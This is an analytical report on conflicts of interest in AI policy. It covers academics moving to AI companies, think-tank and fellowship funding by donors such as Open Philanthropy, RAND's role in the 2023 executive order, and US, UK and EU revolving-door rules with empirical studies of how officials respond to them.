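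Korinek's choice of topics may be a better test of his freedom. In November 2024 he and Jai Vipra published a paper on how the AI industry comes to be concentrated in a few firms, an awkward subject for an employee of one of them. If he keeps publishing on it, including findings that are bad for Anthropic, that would be good evidence that he is free. If he stops, he may have been discouraged, or he may just have moved on to his new project.

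### The case for working inside

Some research is only possible with a company's help. The Anthropic Institute says it has information available only to the builders of frontier systems, and promises to report candidly on what it learns. 爱范儿 reported that Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed its data, computing power and budget to research the safety of the most advanced models. A professor who refuses all help from companies may stay independent but end up studying models that are months out of date.

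Companies can also have a commercial reason to publish bad news. Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, told Field in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that "people tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic sees safety research as a source of profit. Asked what would happen if the institute's findings made the company look bad, he said the founders had similar values about disclosure and that he and the chief executive had recently agreed on the importance of transparency.

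That statement of good intentions doesn't give researchers a right to publish. Clark said the institute has no fixed share of Anthropic's computing power either, and that the company divides most of it week by week according to "what seems most important", though he didn't expect conflicts. Trust is also a reason to publish some bad news, but perhaps not the most damaging findings. Tiku notes that employees of social media companies have accused their employers of keeping research on harm to users private.

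Universities also lose teachers. Ideally, Gonzalez says, a professor would spend two years at a company and return with knowledge that no textbook contains. If most never return, students lose both the professor and the knowledge. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and Bharat Chandar warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation studying AI's effects on workers, told Tiku that she expected the economists at Anthropic and Google to push for the release of more data, but that there isn't "an endless bench" of experts whom the public trusts.

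Companies could give outsiders access without hiring them. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. None of the four is a university. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The assessors don't depend on OpenAI for a salary, but OpenAI still controls what they can see.

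Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to compete with companies at the frontier and concentrate on checking the quality of research and acting as a counterweight to private interests. This would need far less computing power than building models. But to act as a counterweight, universities would still have to test companies' claims, so they would need access that a company can't withdraw after an unfavourable result.

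### University rules and the rules for officials

Section 208 makes some conflicts of interest a crime for American officials, whereas professors mainly answer to their universities. American universities generally require professors to report outside work and income, and many limit consulting to about a day a week. An administrator can approve the reported work, with or without conditions, or refuse it. Professors who break these rules may be disciplined but are not usually prosecuted.

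A good reason for the difference is that officials can use the power of the state, while professors mostly have to persuade people, who can check the professors' evidence and listen to someone else. This reason is weaker when professors make decisions for an institution or advise a government.

Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, advised the university's largest faculty on generative AI and helped it get access to models including Anthropic's Claude. Less than three weeks after Harvard announced that he was stepping down as adviser, Anthropic announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust (The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026)). He is still a professor and was due to remain on the faculty's generative AI committee. The timing doesn't show that the prospect of joining the Trust affected his advice,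 and trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. But if the committee considers whether Harvard should keep using Claude, he should leave that decision to others, as an official would.

A limit on consulting days does little to restrict professors on leave, who can work for a company full time. They may also return with shares they can't yet sell, and still own them while they teach, supervise students and comment on AI policy. Universities could require returning professors to declare these shares to students and readers as well as to administrators.

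In July 2026, Chad Jones was on leave from Stanford, working at Anthropic and serving on a Federal Reserve task force on AI. Anthropic told Tiku that he serves as an independent expert. His advice may well be independent, but his employer has a strong interest in the subject. Whether section 208 applies to him depends on how the Federal Reserve appointed him. Even if it doesn't apply, the task force could publish his tie to Anthropic next to his name and ask him to stay out of any recommendation that would particularly affect the company.

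## Think tanks, their funders and fellowships in government

Few think tank researchers have tenure, and most think tanks depend on grants, donations and contracts. Funders therefore strongly influence how much AI policy research exists and who does it. In Washington, some of the same money also pays people who work in Congress and federal agencies.

### What think tanks do for government

Political appointees usually leave when a new president takes office, and some spend the next few years at a think tank. There they can keep working on the same subjects until another administration appoints them. A think tank can also be a stop between government and a company, as it was for Dean Ball.

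Jason Matheny has moved back and forth between government and think tanks. He ran a research agency for the US intelligence services, became the first director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and then held three technology and security posts in the Biden administration, according to ARLIS, a security laboratory at the University of Maryland. He now heads the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that works mostly for the US government.

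Think tanks also train newcomers. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many AI experts wanted to work there but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. He said it was often easier to hire policy specialists and teach them the basics of AI.

Officials and legislators also want advice they can use quickly, and think tanks supply it as testimony and draft text. Witnesses at the House Science Committee's June 2023 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), included Matheny for RAND, Dewey Murdick for CSET, an investor and the head of the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone can read testimony and see who gave it, but a draft that a think tank emails to an official usually stays private.

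### How an outside body can pay a government worker

Zwetsloot later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. Its fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. They then talk to possible hosts, which can be congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. If a fellow and a host agree on a match, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. Zwetsloot said the fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on.

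In 2023 Horizon paid most fellows a base salary of $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000. It tried not to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

Federal law normally forbids outsiders to pay executive branch employees for their government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 provides an exception that lets agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to two years at a time, while the home employer pays some or all of the salary. The Act applies mainly to executive agencies. Members of Congress take outside fellows under House and Senate ethics rules, although Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the Act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill.

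Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, applies to people on loan to an agency and covers the financial interests of the employer that lent them as well as their own. It doesn't apply to congressional staff or cover a funder's opinions. If a foundation wants strict AI rules because it fears a catastrophe, a fellow whose salary it funds could help write those rules without a financial conflict of interest.

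### The Horizon dispute

In October 2023 Politico reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

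According to Lazzaro's account of the Politico story, fellows worked on AI or related issues for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that help develop AI rules.

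Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks, such as humans losing control of AI, and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Matsakis linked most of Washington's new AI think tanks to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its priorities. She argued that legislators also needed to hear from people outside the movement.

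Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, accused Open Philanthropy of promoting licences for AI developers. She said only some companies could cope with them, which would entrench existing monopolies. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

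Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic. The Anthropic stake was the clearer financial interest because the OpenAI money was a grant.

Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, responded that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they could set up their own legal entity. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine that was hostile to the programme.

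Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the fellowship independently from the beginning. He said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes. Zwetsloot, who had been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months, also said that people who had worked at AI companies were sometimes quite critical of them. Fellows' subjects included biotechnology research in Russia and checking AI tools for unfairness, so they weren't all working on catastrophic risk.

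These replies mainly concern day-to-day control. Open Philanthropy had also provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows, and a programme that depends so heavily on one donor has a reason to keep that donor happy. But the placements show only that the fellows had access. Nobody appears to have compared the bills or questions from offices with fellows to those from similar offices without them.

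Raji's argument about the effects of licensing doesn't reveal the funder's motive. Someone who wanted to protect large AI companies might support licences, but so would someone who sincerely feared dangerous models.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required large AI developers and cloud providers to share their safety tests (Dougall and Ostrowski, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, 2024). In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. The Washington Examiner reported that, shortly before the signing, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the following week.

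Open Philanthropy had also given RAND $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order. Matheny decided how to spend both gifts. The second probably came too late to pay for much work on the order, though RAND may have known the money was coming.

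RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday responded that RAND's job was to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND also said it had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. This is a smaller role than the one Politico described, but both accounts could be true if officials rewrote most of what RAND sent.

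Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded details in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He wrote that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress about six weeks before the signing. The letter is partisan. Cruz wrote it less than two months before a presidential election and presented the order as part of a plan to censor Americans. He also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies.

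Cruz did identify a real tie between RAND and Anthropic. The company had named Matheny as a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, so he appears to have been overseeing one frontier company while RAND advised on rules for all of them. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, and Matheny was no longer on the trust when Anthropic listed its members in 2026.

The match between Alstott's testimony and the order is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than the drafts are. The White House may have adopted RAND's ideas, or Alstott may have recommended measures that he knew officials already favoured. Even the drafts don't show that Open Philanthropy's money changed RAND's advice.

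Section 4 of the order reflected concern about dangerous models, but this view of AI risk did not crowd out other subjects altogether, since other parts of the order dealt with privacy, workers and civil rights. Cruz also claimed that the order protected established AI companies. A reporting duty can protect them if smaller rivals struggle to comply, but this is less likely when the duty applies mainly to large developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

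### Horizon since 2023

Horizon has grown since the dispute. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invited applications for the 2027 class and mentioned a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Horizon has also added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which the listings site Opportunity Desk advertised in 2026. The new fellowship sends experienced people to executive branch offices to work on AI security as soon as possible, whereas the original programme helps people start a career in public service.

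Horizon's funding has also grown, and is harder to trace. The institute spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. In 2024 it received $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, in which donors give money and later recommend where it should go. The filings list these organisations but not the donors.

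RAND's *How We're Funded* lists a gift from National Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving", the name Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025. Horizon's $7.5 million could have come from the same donor, but the tax filings don't show whether it did. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). That policy would rule out a grant from Anthropic but still allow one from a person who owned Anthropic shares.

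Every fellow who completed Horizon's fellowship has stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Founders Pledge recommends charities to donors and wants them to fund Horizon. The claim doesn't show how many alumni work in government, because a policy job could also be at a think tank or perhaps a company. Horizon looks for people who want public careers, so many fellows might have taken similar jobs without the fellowship.

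### From CSET to the White House

Former CSET staff have gone to several of the institutions in these disputes. Matheny went from CSET to the White House and then RAND. Zwetsloot left CSET to start Horizon, which has placed fellows at RAND, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder and has also funded RAND and Horizon. These ties explain why critics saw a coordinated network, though people in a small, new field would probably know one another even without coordination.

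Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who had worked at CSET, became a White House adviser on AI under Biden through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The conservative Washington Examiner examined his role in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had carefully followed the law and the ethics rules, and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House officials. He said Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

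His reply deals with who gave him instructions, but a funder can have influence without giving any. Paying for a centre that trains and employs AI policy experts increases the number of experts a president can hire. The president still decides whether to hire them and can ignore their advice.

People on loan have a job to return to, so they may give unwelcome advice more easily than a political appointee who would be unemployed if dismissed. But they also have to think about their employer's reputation and grants.

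### Who pays for opposing views

Open Philanthropy's money reached other groups worried about advanced AI. Matsakis reported that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) got its funding from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. But Eric Gastfriend, who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, told her that he was funding that group himself. He had also co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard. His case suggests that people with these concerns would have set up some groups without Open Philanthropy's money.

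The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) wanted to avoid catastrophic risks. Its founder, Daniel Colson, said its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had investments that AIPI's proposals would affect.

Other organisations emphasise competition with China and faster adoption of AI. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, co-founded and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, which held an AI exhibition in Washington in June 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, reported that military leaders there discussed how AI was changing the battlefield. That week she also attended the Washington AI Network's gala, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke and the sponsors included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The AI Now Institute, which opposes much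 of this agenda, accused AI companies of using government subsidies and contracts to reduce their business risks.

Companies also pay to train officials. Microsoft and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, fund a centre that helps government leaders understand and use AI. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the centre. Officials may well need this training, but Microsoft and Google both sell AI and could gain customers from it.

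| Organisation | Main aim in AI | Known funding | What readers can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Research, mostly for government | Federal agencies, foundations and individual donors | How much each donor gave |
| Horizon | Placing experts in policy jobs | Open Philanthropy at first, later donor-advised funds | Who recommended the largest 2024 grants |
| IAPS | Reducing risks from frontier AI | Rethink Priorities, itself an Open Philanthropy grantee | How much of that grant reached IAPS |
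| AIPI | Avoiding catastrophic risks | Technology and finance donors | The first donors' names |
| Partnership for Public Service | Helping officials use AI | Google.org and Microsoft | The size of their support |

The table covers known funding at different dates, and the entries for IAPS and AIPI describe 2023.

RAND had revenue of $469.7 million in its 2025 financial year. About 71 per cent came from federal agencies and only 0.6 per cent from private companies. RAND names everyone who gave at least $100,000. These donors include Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and the Charles Koch Foundation, whose founder has long supported light regulation. The list doesn't show whether either donor funded AI research.

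Open Philanthropy's gifts look small by these figures. It gave RAND another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, which would be about 0.5 per cent of the year's revenue. But AI policy is a small part of RAND's work. Open Philanthropy says another of its gifts, of $6 million, went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and losing such a gift could matter far more to that centre than to RAND as a whole.

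Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, the Washington Examiner reported. The stake was reportedly worth about $500 million. He no longer gains personally if Anthropic's value rises. If the charity keeps the shares, however, a rise would leave it with more to give away, so groups that rely on its grants could still benefit indirectly.

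Open Philanthropy published the amount and purpose of its RAND grants and who recommended them, which is more than many recipients disclose about their donors. Think tanks would help readers most by also stating, on each AI publication, who paid for it and whether those funders own large stakes in AI companies. A general list of donors doesn't show which of them had an interest in a particular report.

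### Ben Bernanke and Anthropic's trust

Think tank scholars can also have a direct role at a company. In 2026 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust while a distinguished fellow at the Brookings Institution. The other trustees then included Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, and Tino Cuéllar, who later became an Anthropic executive. Matsakis reported that Fontaine's think tank had received money from Open Philanthropy.

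Anthropic says it pays trustees only for their time, so Bernanke would not lose money on shares if he supported a rule that halved the company's value. But he might still hesitate to criticise a company he helps oversee, or he might know things about it that he couldn't put in a Brookings paper.

Bernanke will both help oversee Anthropic and advise on its economic research. If he helped design a study that found large job losses, he might struggle to judge independently whether Anthropic had handled the results well. Anthropic also has a say in choosing trustees, which could make a strong critic less likely to be chosen.

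The arrangement has advantages for the public. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and may notice dangers that AI engineers miss, and his reputation doesn't depend on Anthropic. He said he hoped to contribute to its mission of making AI's long-run benefits far outweigh its risks. Anthropic identified him as a Brookings scholar when it announced the appointment, but didn't say how much it would pay him. Readers of his future work on AI should also be told about the trust.

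### What public comments can show

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence that different kinds of organisation give regulators. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and sorted commenters into businesses, trade groups, universities, government bodies, civil society organisations and individuals.

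Civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length. They cited every kind of source more often, including research, laws and government documents. Tran and colleagues interpret this as the work of "honest brokers", experts who broaden the choices open to policymakers instead of promoting one.

That interpretation goes further than the data. The study doesn't record which policies the comments supported, and an organisation could cite 50 papers that all favour the same rule. Tran and colleagues mention research by Alexander Furnas and two co-authors on congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties, which found that only 5 per cent of the scientific papers these bodies cited were cited by both sides.

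Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. They included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. This suggests that self-citation varies more between individual organisations than between sectors. The study doesn't separate think tanks from other civil society groups or measure their funding, so it can't show whether donors affect the evidence think tanks use.

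### Choosing people or changing their minds

The public evidence mostly shows funders choosing people whose work they already like. Open Philanthropy said it gave RAND $5.5 million because it had been impressed with Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, and it let him decide how to spend the money. A funder that trusts someone's judgement this much may not need to tell them what to conclude.

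Choosing people can still change the advice that government receives. Suppose ten think tanks each publish two AI papers a year, and three of them write mainly about catastrophic risk. Those three produce six of the 20 papers, or 30 per cent. If a donor pays each of those three to publish six papers instead, they will produce 18 of 32, or 56 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind, but a congressional aide who reads all the papers will now see more about catastrophic risk than about all other subjects combined.

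This is the most plausible version of the complaint about Open Philanthropy, and it can be true even if everyone acted honestly. Whether the extra attention is excessive depends on how serious the risk is and how much attention it would otherwise get. Companies also influence what officials hear by spending on lobbying and events, so one donor's effect can't be judged in isolation.

No study appears to show that a donor changed an AI think tank's conclusions. The closest public allegation is Brad Carson's claim that technology companies stopped former academics from publishing policy papers, but those companies employed the authors. A donor's influence could be much harder to see, because a researcher who fears losing a grant may never write a paper the donor would dislike.

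## Rules on changing jobs and what they achieve

An American official who tests AI models can usually join the company that built those models the day after leaving government. The law mainly limits whom former officials may contact on a new employer's behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) mentions only narrow restrictions on taking a job itself, for procurement officials and bank examiners. Dan Driscoll could therefore join OpenAI two months after he stopped running the Army.

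### What American law restricts

The main statute is 18 U.S.C. 207, which covers people who leave the executive branch. Three of its limits matter most to someone joining an AI company.

- Officials who personally handled a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, may never try to influence the government about it for somebody else. This lasts as long as the matter does.
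- For two years, officials may not do so on matters that were pending under their authority in their last year, even if they took no part.
- For one year, senior officials may not contact their former agency to seek any official action for somebody else, even on a matter that began after they left.

The statute also has two narrower one-year bans. One bars former officials from helping with trade or treaty negotiations they worked on, and the other bars former senior officials from helping foreign governments influence the US government.

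The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) explains how the one-year bar for senior employees applies to the department's staff, including those at CAISI. Civilian officials count as senior if their base pay, excluding bonuses and extra pay for expensive cities, is at least $197,220 a year. Most government scientists earn less than about $200,000, so the bar probably never applies to many CAISI testers.

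The bar is also narrow for those it covers. The department treats NIST, which houses CAISI, as a separate agency. A senior CAISI official who joined an AI company could not lobby NIST for a year, but could immediately lobby the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the same department that controls exports of AI chips. The bar extends to the whole department only for officials confirmed by the Senate, such as the director of NIST.

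Suppose a senior CAISI official personally tests a company's model and then joins that company. The table applies the guidance to things the company might want from the official. It assumes that testing a named company's model counts as a matter with specific parties, which an ethics lawyer would need to confirm.

| What the company wants the former official to do | First year | Second year | Later |
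|---|---|---|---|
| Ask CAISI to change its report on that model | No | No | No |
| Ask CAISI to change a report on another model, which colleagues tested under the official's authority but without their involvement | No | No | Yes |
| Argue to CAISI for a new testing standard for all developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Argue to the Bureau of Industry and Security for looser rules on chip exports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
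| Advise colleagues on how to argue with CAISI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell colleagues about a rival's unpublished test results | No | No | No |

Under the limits on contact, sending an idea through a colleague counts as contact if the former official intends CAISI to know where it came from, and sitting silently in a meeting can count too if the aim is to influence it. A violation can bring up to five years in prison. But the Secretary of Commerce can certify a former official to pass on scientific or technical information, which could help if a company discovered a dangerous flaw and its best expert had just left CAISI.

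The rules leave a much bigger gap for behind-the-scenes advice. The former official could write the company's argument, predict CAISI's objections and suggest whom to approach, as long as somebody else made the contact and the advice contained no protected information. That last condition would be hard to enforce, because a tester's sense of what worries former colleagues isn't written in any document. But this knowledge also helps a company prepare properly for tests, and banning its use would almost amount to barring former officials from the job.

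People who write rules face fewer restrictions than people who handle individual cases. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law for serving officials, covers work on a rule for all frontier developers. The permanent and two-year limits on former officials in section 207 don't, because such a rule involves no specific party. An official could help decide which models a rule covers, leave for a company that wanted a different threshold, and argue for that threshold in person a year after leaving. An official paid less than $197,220 could argue for it immediately after leaving.

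### Ethics pledges

Bill Clinton, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden each added to these limits by making political appointees sign an ethics pledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021) compares the four. In his first term, Trump imposed a five-year ban on lobbying, then cancelled it as he left office. Biden's pledge extended the one-year bar to two years. It also stopped senior appointees, for a year, from helping with lobbying they couldn't do themselves, which partly closed the gap for behind-the-scenes advice.

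Trump revoked Biden's pledge in January 2025 and had not replaced it by February 2026, according to *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse* (Headley, 2026). During his campaign, he had promised to ban officials from taking jobs at companies they regulate. The White House did not tell Headley whether it planned new restrictions.

Political appointees sign these pledges but career staff don't, so a new one wouldn't cover many of the people who test models. It would also last only as long as the president wanted it to. Congress could solve the second problem by putting a pledge's terms into law, one of the options the Congressional Research Service lists.

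### The British system

Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, former ministers must ask for advice about any job they want to take within two years of leaving office, and may not lobby the government during that time. The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* explains that reviewers consider whether a job might look like a reward for decisions in office, and whether the employer could misuse what the minister knows. They can recommend a delay, limits on the work or, in exceptional cases, turning the job down.

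The rules for civil servants depend on rank. Permanent secretaries, who run departments, are expected to wait three months before taking an outside job. They and the next rank down, directors general, may not lobby the government for two years after leaving. More junior officials, including most testers at UK AISI, need approval only in some circumstances, such as when they have made regulatory decisions affecting the new employer. Their own departments usually handle these cases.

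Until 13 October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) reviewed the most senior cases. Its advice had no legal force, and its former chair, Lord Pickles, called the committee "toothless". When it closed, ACOBA (2025) directed former ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, Sir Laurie Magnus, and the most senior officials to the Civil Service Commission. The Commission's *2025/26 Advice* includes decisions on Sue Gray, once Keir Starmer's chief of staff, and Matthew Rycroft, a former permanent secretary at the Home Office.

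The government kept the rules but added a penalty. Nick Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the prime minister could now ask ministers who seriously broke the rules to repay their severance. He also said the Civil Service Commission would regularly audit departments' decisions about junior staff. The audits may matter more for AI testing, where few people are senior enough for the commission to review their cases individually.

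Severance is three months' ministerial salary, or roughly £17,000 for a cabinet minister. For a former minister earning a hypothetical £400,000 a year at an AI company, the repayment would equal just over two weeks' pay. The Institute for Government says the government can't force anyone to repay severance without new legislation. A public finding against the minister would probably hurt them more than the repayment, particularly if the company had hired them for their reputation.

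#### Rishi Sunak at Anthropic and Microsoft

Rishi Sunak, whose government set up the body that became UK AISI, resigned as prime minister in July 2024. ACOBA published its advice on his paid roles at Anthropic and Microsoft 15 months later, days before it closed. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic role, ACOBA said it had considered his decisions in office and the information and influence he might offer the company.

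Rishi Sunak was still a member of Parliament when he took roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) was particularly worried about access and influence because of the debate over companies' attempts to lobby on AI regulation. It set conditions on both roles to limit any "unfair advantage" he could give his employers. *UK's ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported that ACOBA told Sunak not to lobby the government for Microsoft, where he would advise part-time on economic and geopolitical trends. Sunak said he would not "personally financially benefit" from the Microsoft role because his salary would go to his charity.

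Giving away the salary answers the suspicion that Sunak took the job for money, but it doesn't affect what Microsoft gains from his contacts and knowledge, which were ACOBA's main concern. Conditions under the rules can last no more than two years after a minister leaves office. Sunak's had less than ten months left when ACOBA published them, and they had expired by the end of July 2026. Parliament's ban on paid advocacy applies to him for as long as he is an MP.

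Anthropic had also hired Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, who joined its external affairs team in May 2025, a year after leaving government. ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025) records that he too accepted conditions. Because reviewers consider each person separately, they could find each appointment acceptable without asking how much a company gains by hiring both a former prime minister and his closest aide. They have no say over people who left government long ago, such as George Osborne, who stopped being chancellor in 2016 and, according to The Next Web, now works for OpenAI.

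#### The European Union

The European Union can restrict which jobs its former staff take, whereas Britain's advisers could only make recommendations. Under Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations, former officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job is related to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. For a year after leaving, senior officials normally may not lobby former colleagues on matters they were responsible for. These rules cover the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission could therefore stop one of the office's officials from joining one of those developers.

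### Federal staff who keep their pay down

The American one-year bar applies only at or above a particular salary, so officials can avoid it by turning down a raise. Researchers can use those choices to see how much officials value a future private job.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for federal staff who kept their salaries below the threshold for post-employment restrictions. They used about 22 million annual payroll records of civilian staff from 2004 to 2021, when the threshold reached $172,400. If staff were avoiding the restrictions, unusually many should earn just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Otherwise, the number of people at each salary should change smoothly around that figure.

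The researchers estimated what a smooth pattern would look like at each of 166 agencies, allowing for people who cluster at the top of ordinary pay grades. They found significant clusters just below the threshold in 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Department of Energy had no such cluster. The 33 agencies tended to have more freedom from political supervision and to deal with better-paying industries.

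In these agencies, an average of 49 per cent of the staff who would have earned just above the threshold responded to it, and they were willing to give up as much as $6,388 a year, or 7.4 per cent of the average salary. If the smooth pattern predicts 100 people with salaries just above the threshold and there are only 51, the other 49 have presumably kept their pay down. Kalmenovitz and colleagues treat the 49 per cent as the share of all staff at the 33 agencies who are thinking about private jobs, but most staff earn too little for the threshold to affect them. Only 4.3 per cent were ever within $5,000 below it.

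The estimated size of the effect also depends heavily on method. In a July 2023 draft, three months before the version with these figures, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that 31 per cent of staff responded and that they gave up $11,000.

The evidence that people deliberately avoid the bar is much stronger. SEC staff were exempt from it for about ten years, and a cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended in April 2014. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a made-up threshold $20,000 lower, they found clusters in just two agencies.

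The people in the clusters had received more promotions and larger bonuses than colleagues with similar salaries, but their promotions slowed as they approached the threshold. They were more likely to leave government, and those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists, although only 0.19 per cent of all leavers did so.

### Signs of leniency

Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested whether the prospect of a private job affected enforcement by studying 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. Once the bar applied, lawyers just above the threshold had less to gain from leaving than those just below it, so they should have become stricter if hopes of a job had been making them lenient. The two groups had been similar before the change, but afterwards the lawyers above the threshold brought more cases than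 those below it, including more fraud cases and more that the defendant contested.

Selection could explain some of this. The share of these lawyers paid below the threshold rose from 64 per cent before the change to 94 per cent after it. The few who remained above it had not kept their pay down to avoid the bar, so they may have been people who planned to stay at the SEC and cared most about enforcement. The group above the threshold might therefore have become stricter even if no individual lawyer had.

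The researchers also found that the 33 agencies had about 15 per cent fewer rules requiring paperwork than other agencies, and that their rules took companies less time to follow. This is weaker evidence of leniency, because agencies differ in many ways and reducing paperwork can be good rule-making. The estimate was also much higher in the July draft, at 51 per cent fewer rules.

By contrast, *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found stricter enforcement by regulators who had moved between government and business, as did Duchin and Wang's study of agency heads. Both this and Kalmenovitz's other finding could be true, since experience in business might make people stricter while the hope of a future job made them more lenient.

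### What longer bars might cost

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate how other policies would affect leniency and the number of people willing to work for the government.

| Change | Leniency | Supply of government staff |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the one-year bar to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Abolish the bar | Up 1.7% | Up 0.18% |
| Double the cost to officials of being lenient, for example through closer monitoring | Down 50.2% | Down 4.1% |

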